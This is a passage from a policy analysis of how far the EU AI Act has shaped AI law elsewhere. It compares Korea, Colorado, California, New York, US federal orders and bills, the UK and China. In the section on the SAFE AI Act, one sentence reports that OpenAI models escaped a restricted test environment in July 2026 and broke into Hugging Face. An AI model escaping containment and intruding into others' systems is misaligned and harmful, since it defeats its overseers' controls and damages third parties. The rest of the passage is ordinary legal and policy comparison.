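Schwab and colleagues offer a broader view, though they counted rules relevant to general-purpose AI, not copies of the Act. They chose twenty jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU itself, France and Germany. In June and July 2026 they searched the original legal texts for provisions on assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the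 findings for each jurisdiction.

The search found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of those provisions are in binding law, including 26 in the EU, 18 in Brazil, 12 in the United Kingdom and eight in Korea. Seven jurisdictions have no binding instrument on the subject: Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa. Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU to have passed a law on its own initiative that imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models.

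The researchers mainly conclude that these governments address the same subjects in similar terms but rarely require anything of the companies that build the models. Outside Korea, governments took the high-risk category from the Act, but none adopted its general-purpose category by name. The comparison somewhat favours the EU, because the researchers built their framework partly from the Act, and the sample excludes Vietnam and Kazakhstan.

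Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose stricter duties on providers. The countries with the most demanding drafts mostly have small AI industries, while several countries with larger industries prefer voluntary rules. It is unclear whether one causes the other, but a country with few AI developers has fewer companies that might lobby against a strict law.

Documents with similar wording can also have different priorities. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) notes that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some wording with the Act. But the strategy divides risks into environmental, system-level and structural risks and risks to African values. The environmental category covers electronic waste and the water that data centres use, which matter in countries with a history of pollution by foreign mining and oil companies. A Nigerian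 bill from 2023 calls for risk assessment without setting any risk levels.

### Why so few governments have copied it

Bologa attributes countries' reluctance to copy the Act to its complexity and cost. The Act combines product checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which even EU lawyers find hard to understand, and companies pay for much of their compliance before they can sell anything. Britain and Japan let a company release a product and monitor it afterwards. A government that expects more benefit than harm from AI will probably find that approach more attractive. Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal staff to administer the rules for high-risk systems even if they want them, and that others now avoid following Brussels for reasons of digital sovereignty.

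Governments have rejected more than the expensive parts of the Act, which weakens Bologa's point about cost. Korea, for example, also left out the bans, even though they cost a government little to enact and most companies can obey them at no cost.

The Act's design is another obstacle to copying it. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it used its power over the single market and wrote the Act as a product safety law. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that this protects rights poorly. Product safety law measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of an event by its severity, which suits a faulty medical device better than a practice that does slight harm to each person but serious harm in total. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so providers and private standards bodies must decide what they mean. A country whose parliament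 can legislate on rights directly does not need to protect them through product safety law.

Almada and Radu nevertheless expected the Act to spread, and they worried that countries copying it would adopt the form of EU law along with the Act's gaps in protecting rights. The Council of Europe's convention might have filled those gaps, but the EU was pressing for it to follow the Act's approach. The danger is greater where a country's other laws are weaker. A job applicant in the Netherlands can also rely on the GDPR and EU anti-discrimination law, but a country that copies the Act does not get those laws with it. Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring gives people little protection unless the country's courts will enforce it against the state. Brazil's bill is a counterexample, since its drafters tried to add the rights protections they thought the Act lacked.

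Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that copying is the right measure. He sees the Act as one experiment among several. No government yet knows how best to regulate AI, so regulators watch one another and adapt what seems useful, and the EU can expect to learn as much from others as they learn from it. Much of the Act is procedural and open-ended, which suits an experiment better than a finished standard.

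Crum's account fits Korea well, and the EU's own use of the OECD definition shows that the EU borrows from others too. Its weakness is that almost any mix of similar and different laws would fit it. The Brussels effect is easier to disprove because it predicts that other countries' rules will move towards the EU's level of strictness. There is little sign of that outside a few bills that have not passed.

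Defenders of the thesis can reply that partial borrowing is still influence, and that a de jure effect requires nothing more. A Korean company that sorts its products by risk is better prepared for the Act than one that has never done so. This reply fits the definition, but Bradford's argument was forceful because it was about strict rules spreading. A law with a maximum fine of €21,000 gives a company little reason to change a product.

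### Does postponement weaken the model?

The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules gave critics a new argument. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues summarise, treats the repeated delays as evidence that the Act has faltered. Governments also cannot learn from the results of rules that no company has yet had to follow. Korea, Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam all legislated without waiting for those results, so whatever they took from the high-risk rules was imitation rather than learning.

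The postponement also cannot explain most of the failures. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, ten months before the Commission proposed the delay, and Korea had already set its low fines by then. Chile's bill faced domestic opposition and a change of government.

The EU's postponement is more likely to affect bills that are still pending. Opponents of Brazil's bill can now quote the EU's own warnings about missing technical standards and compliance costs. The missing standards also delay the Act's influence through international bodies, because the ISO cannot borrow from unfinished European standards.

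For now, the delay probably discourages other countries from copying the Act more than the simplification in the same amendments encourages them. A legislature that wants to see how the high-risk rules work before copying them will have to wait until at least 2028. Simpler rules are easier to copy, but the amendments didn't simplify the Act enough to answer Bologa's complaint about complexity. A government that copied the high-risk chapter today would still need assessors, standards and trained regulators.

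## The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the Act, though some states might. They thought China was more likely to copy it than the United States, because China had often borrowed from EU law. They also expected the Brussels effect to be stronger than a "Washington effect" or a "Beijing effect", meaning the spread of American or Chinese rules by the same routes. They argued against a Washington effect on the grounds that the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU.

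Congress has still not passed a general AI law, so the first forecast has held. The others have fared less evenly.

### Colorado's high-risk law

Colorado came closer to the Act than any other state. In May 2024 it passed a law on "high-risk" AI that covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, but it later postponed the start from February to June 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so the original never took effect.

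| | EU high-risk rules | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Listed uses and some regulated products | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Automated tools that materially influence such a decision |
| Risk management | Required of providers | Required of deployers | None |
| Assessment | Conformity assessment before sale; some deployers also assess effects on fundamental rights | Impact assessment every year | None |
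| Notices and records | Required | Required | Required |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |
| Starts | December 2027 for listed uses | Never took effect | January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

The 2024 law resembled the EU AI Act but did not mention it. It required deployers to measure their risk programmes against a framework from the US standards agency NIST and an ISO standard. The shared word "deployer" is weak evidence of EU influence. The Commission's 2021 draft said "user", and a Californian bill was already using "deployer" in early 2023, before the European Parliament adopted the term.

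The EU's influence on the repeal is also hard to establish. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's agreement to delay its own rules among the signs of worry about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider. But EU negotiators reached that agreement in the same month as the repeal, so it can hardly have prompted the committee that drafted the new law, though the Commission's November 2025 proposal for a delay might have. Colorado also had domestic reasons. xAI had sued to overturn the 2024 law, and the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, now calls it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

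### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both regulate the most advanced models, so the relevant comparison is with the EU AI Act's rules for such models and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice.

| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26; most duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California |
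| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; summary published if needed | Published | Published |
| Report on a new model | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published |
| Outside evaluation | Usually expected | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
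| Copyright policy and training data summary | Required | Not in this law | Not in this law |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan share a core requirement that companies have a written safety framework and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, despite the federal government's hostility to AI regulation.

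The EU is only one possible source of that consensus. SB 53's legislative findings credit an expert group convened by California's governor, and say that the main developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the EU published the Code, sixteen companies had promised to publish them. EU and California drafters were probably both turning existing company practice into rules.

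California's influence on New York is clearer. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it built on California's framework. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also resembles the two state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies a few differences, such as the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Siegmann and Anderljung had also mentioned that state laws could shape federal rules, which they called a "California effect". States did copy a strict jurisdiction, as the forecast allowed, but for frontier models they mainly copied California.

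California is also stricter than the EU on publication. The Code lets a company send its full framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary, and even the summary is needed only where publication helps to reduce risk. Californian law may therefore be the reason Europeans can read an American developer's full framework.

In 2025 California postponed its law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio to 2 August 2026, when the EU Act's transparency duties were due to begin. The choice of date suggests that California was paying attention to the EU Act. A shared start date is convenient for companies, but it is minor compared with the differences in the table.

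### Washington's case against the Act

The Trump administration has opposed strict AI rules in US states and in Europe. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained in place. But the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado (Pillsbury, 2026), and a state considering an EU-style law now has to expect a federal lawsuit.

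Washington used trade threats to put pressure on the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service firms. The main targets were digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms, but the AI Act also came under pressure. In November 2025 *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the Commission was considering softening the Act after a backlash from the US government and large technology companies.

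Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier instead said the concerns came from industry and member states, and that it was not for a third country to decide EU rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, reportedly called the digital rules non-negotiable in trade talks, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. The missing technical standards were a problem regardless of Washington's views, and the EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, which affect American companies most. Trade pressure is therefore at most a partial explanation for the delay.

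In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear most of the Act's cost because they supply most of the AI it regulates most heavily. Of the 12 developers likely to have trained a model above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, while Chinese ones receive 0.03%. American companies must therefore spend money on compliance and fines in Europe that Chinese companies can spend on research and on markets in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

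Nagrath also objects to fines based on worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, and it earns about $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum fine of 7%, which applies only to banned practices, would be $19.7 billion, more than its entire AI revenue. The 3% maximum for other breaches would be about $8.5 billion, which is still probably more than Microsoft earns from AI in Europe.

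However, these ceilings and market shares do not measure the cost of compliance. Several of the companies concerned signed the Code voluntarily, which suggests they can bear that cost. A Chinese company that won a large share of the European market would face the same duties. Nagrath's figures also support part of Bradford's theory, because companies with so many European customers cannot easily leave. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, likewise says in *US AI companies obey EU rules, lawmaker says* (Hersey, 2025) that the big American companies comply because the European market is large and their margins there are high.

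Virkkunen's public reply addresses American resistance to international AI rules more than the cost of the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she argued that well-designed regulation creates the trust innovation depends on, and promised to keep enforcing the Act while seeking an international agreement. The same issue summarises a New York Times report that the Act, once hailed as a blueprint, has become a cautionary tale, and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. A global pact would be a treaty rather than an example of the Brussels effect. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November.

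### Approval before release

While criticising European regulation, the administration began to control the most advanced American models. An order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before releasing it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In July, CNBC's sources said that officials were dictating which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though a White House official denied that the government approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

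The US administration finished a framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

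The EU has no equivalent government testing of general-purpose models before release. A provider assesses its own model and reports to the AI Office, which can restrict the model later but does not approve it first. If a developer delays a worldwide release for 30 days while American officials test the model, European customers wait as long as American ones. That would be a de facto Washington effect, and it would arise for the reason Bradford gives, because the company has one model and prefers one launch. American export controls, which have already interrupted European access to some models, are different because they apply directly to foreign sales.

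Three proposals in Congress would put federal control of frontier AI into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to test the models.

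The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, and developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. The EU Act generally exempts testing before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the New York Times reported that it was unclear how the EU Act applied to the incident. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would have had a role before any release.

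A country's rules can spread through the market only if they are stricter than others on at least one point. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, the EU would no longer have the strictest rules on releasing frontier models. A company that had satisfied American evaluators might have to change very little for Europe, and any protection its customers elsewhere received would come more from American law. The EU would still have stricter rules on copyright policies, training data summaries, hiring software and banned uses. Its influence would then depend on its rules for documents and particular applications, and companies can adapt most applications to separate markets more easily than they can a frontier model.

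American regulators would also have an advantage in enforcement because the leading Western developers have their offices, staff and much of their computing power in the United States. A regulator there could inspect a model during training, whereas the AI Office depends mainly on its power over sales in Europe.

None of the proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The original FRONTIER Act had several Republican sponsors in July, but its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. Any of the proposals would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But an American law stricter than the EU's, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought unlikely, is now a serious possibility.

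### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act, and chose to have its existing regulators oversee AI. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for them to apply within their own fields. For example, the data protection authority deals with personal data used in hiring software, and the financial regulator deals with AI in banks. Britain has no general list of high-risk systems and no conformity assessment specific to AI.

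The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Schwab and colleagues found no such law in Britain as of mid-2026. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it needs the developers' agreement to do so.

Britain has loosened some of the EU law it inherited. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, although people can still contest those decisions and ask for a human to intervene. A London company that sells screening software to an employer in Dublin will have to meet the EU's high-risk rules. British law requires much less if the company sells the same software in Manchester, so it must decide whether a second version is worth making.

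There is little public evidence of which choice British companies make. GovAI found that American developers delayed or withheld fewer language models in the UK than in the EU, which suggests that they do not automatically treat the two as one market.

Britain may also influence the EU. McNamara expects Britain's next steps on AI regulation to affect the EU's, and The EU AI Act Newsletter has suggested that the AI Office could follow the British institute's example by hiring experts from large technology companies.

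### China

China has regulated AI one technology at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, more than two years before the AI Act became law. They let users turn off personalised recommendations, restrict unfair price differences between customers, and require delivery platforms to protect workers when an algorithm sets their orders and pay. The closest EU equivalent to the rule on turning off recommendations is in the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The AI Act treats software that allocates work as high-risk.

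China's rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Providers must use lawful training data and respect intellectual property, a requirement similar to the Act's later copyright duties. But they must also keep output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The EU does not require chatbots to conform to a political ideology or be registered before launch. China's rules mainly restrain companies, whereas the Act also bans some uses of AI by governments. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that China would leave out protections against the state.

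Chinese and EU rules match most closely on labelling. Since September 2025 China has required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata, almost a year before the Act's marking duty began. The Commission had proposed requiring people to disclose deepfakes in 2021, before China published its first draft rules on such content in January 2022. But a Chinese rule in force since January 2023 required hidden technical marks, which the Commission's proposal did not. Each side could have learned from the other, or both could have responded to the same fakes.

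There is therefore little evidence so far for the forecast that China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act. The main obstacle, which Siegmann and Anderljung had recognised, was that China began writing its own rules before the EU finished the Act.

They were also sceptical of a Beijing effect, because companies often make separate products for China. ByteDance, for example, runs Douyin there and TikTok abroad. China's generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that exports a chatbot does not have to apply them to foreign users.

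Some Chinese rules may affect users abroad through the models themselves. If a developer trains a model to avoid subjects that Chinese censors dislike and then releases the weights publicly, users abroad receive the same restrictions. DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when people ran it outside China. This is a de facto Beijing effect, but a fragile one, because foreign developers can retrain the model themselves without DeepSeek having to maintain a second one. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer such questions.

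Developers who export a model to the EU also come under the Act, even if the model is free. Providers of models with openly available weights are exempt from some documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a training data summary. Few Chinese companies appear to comply so far, since the AI Accountability Lab found only one summary from a Chinese company.

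The EU has limited leverage over Chinese AI developers. Nagrath cites figures showing that 2% of German companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen, while more than 76% rely on American models. The developers also earn little in Europe from downloaded models, so they have little revenue to lose there. The EU can more easily enforce the Act against a German company that builds a hiring tool on Qwen, because that company will be the provider of a high-risk system whatever Alibaba does.

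China's neighbours have not clearly followed its model either. The governments of Vietnam and Kazakhstan might share China's regulatory aims, but their new AI laws sort systems by level of risk, as the EU AI Act does.
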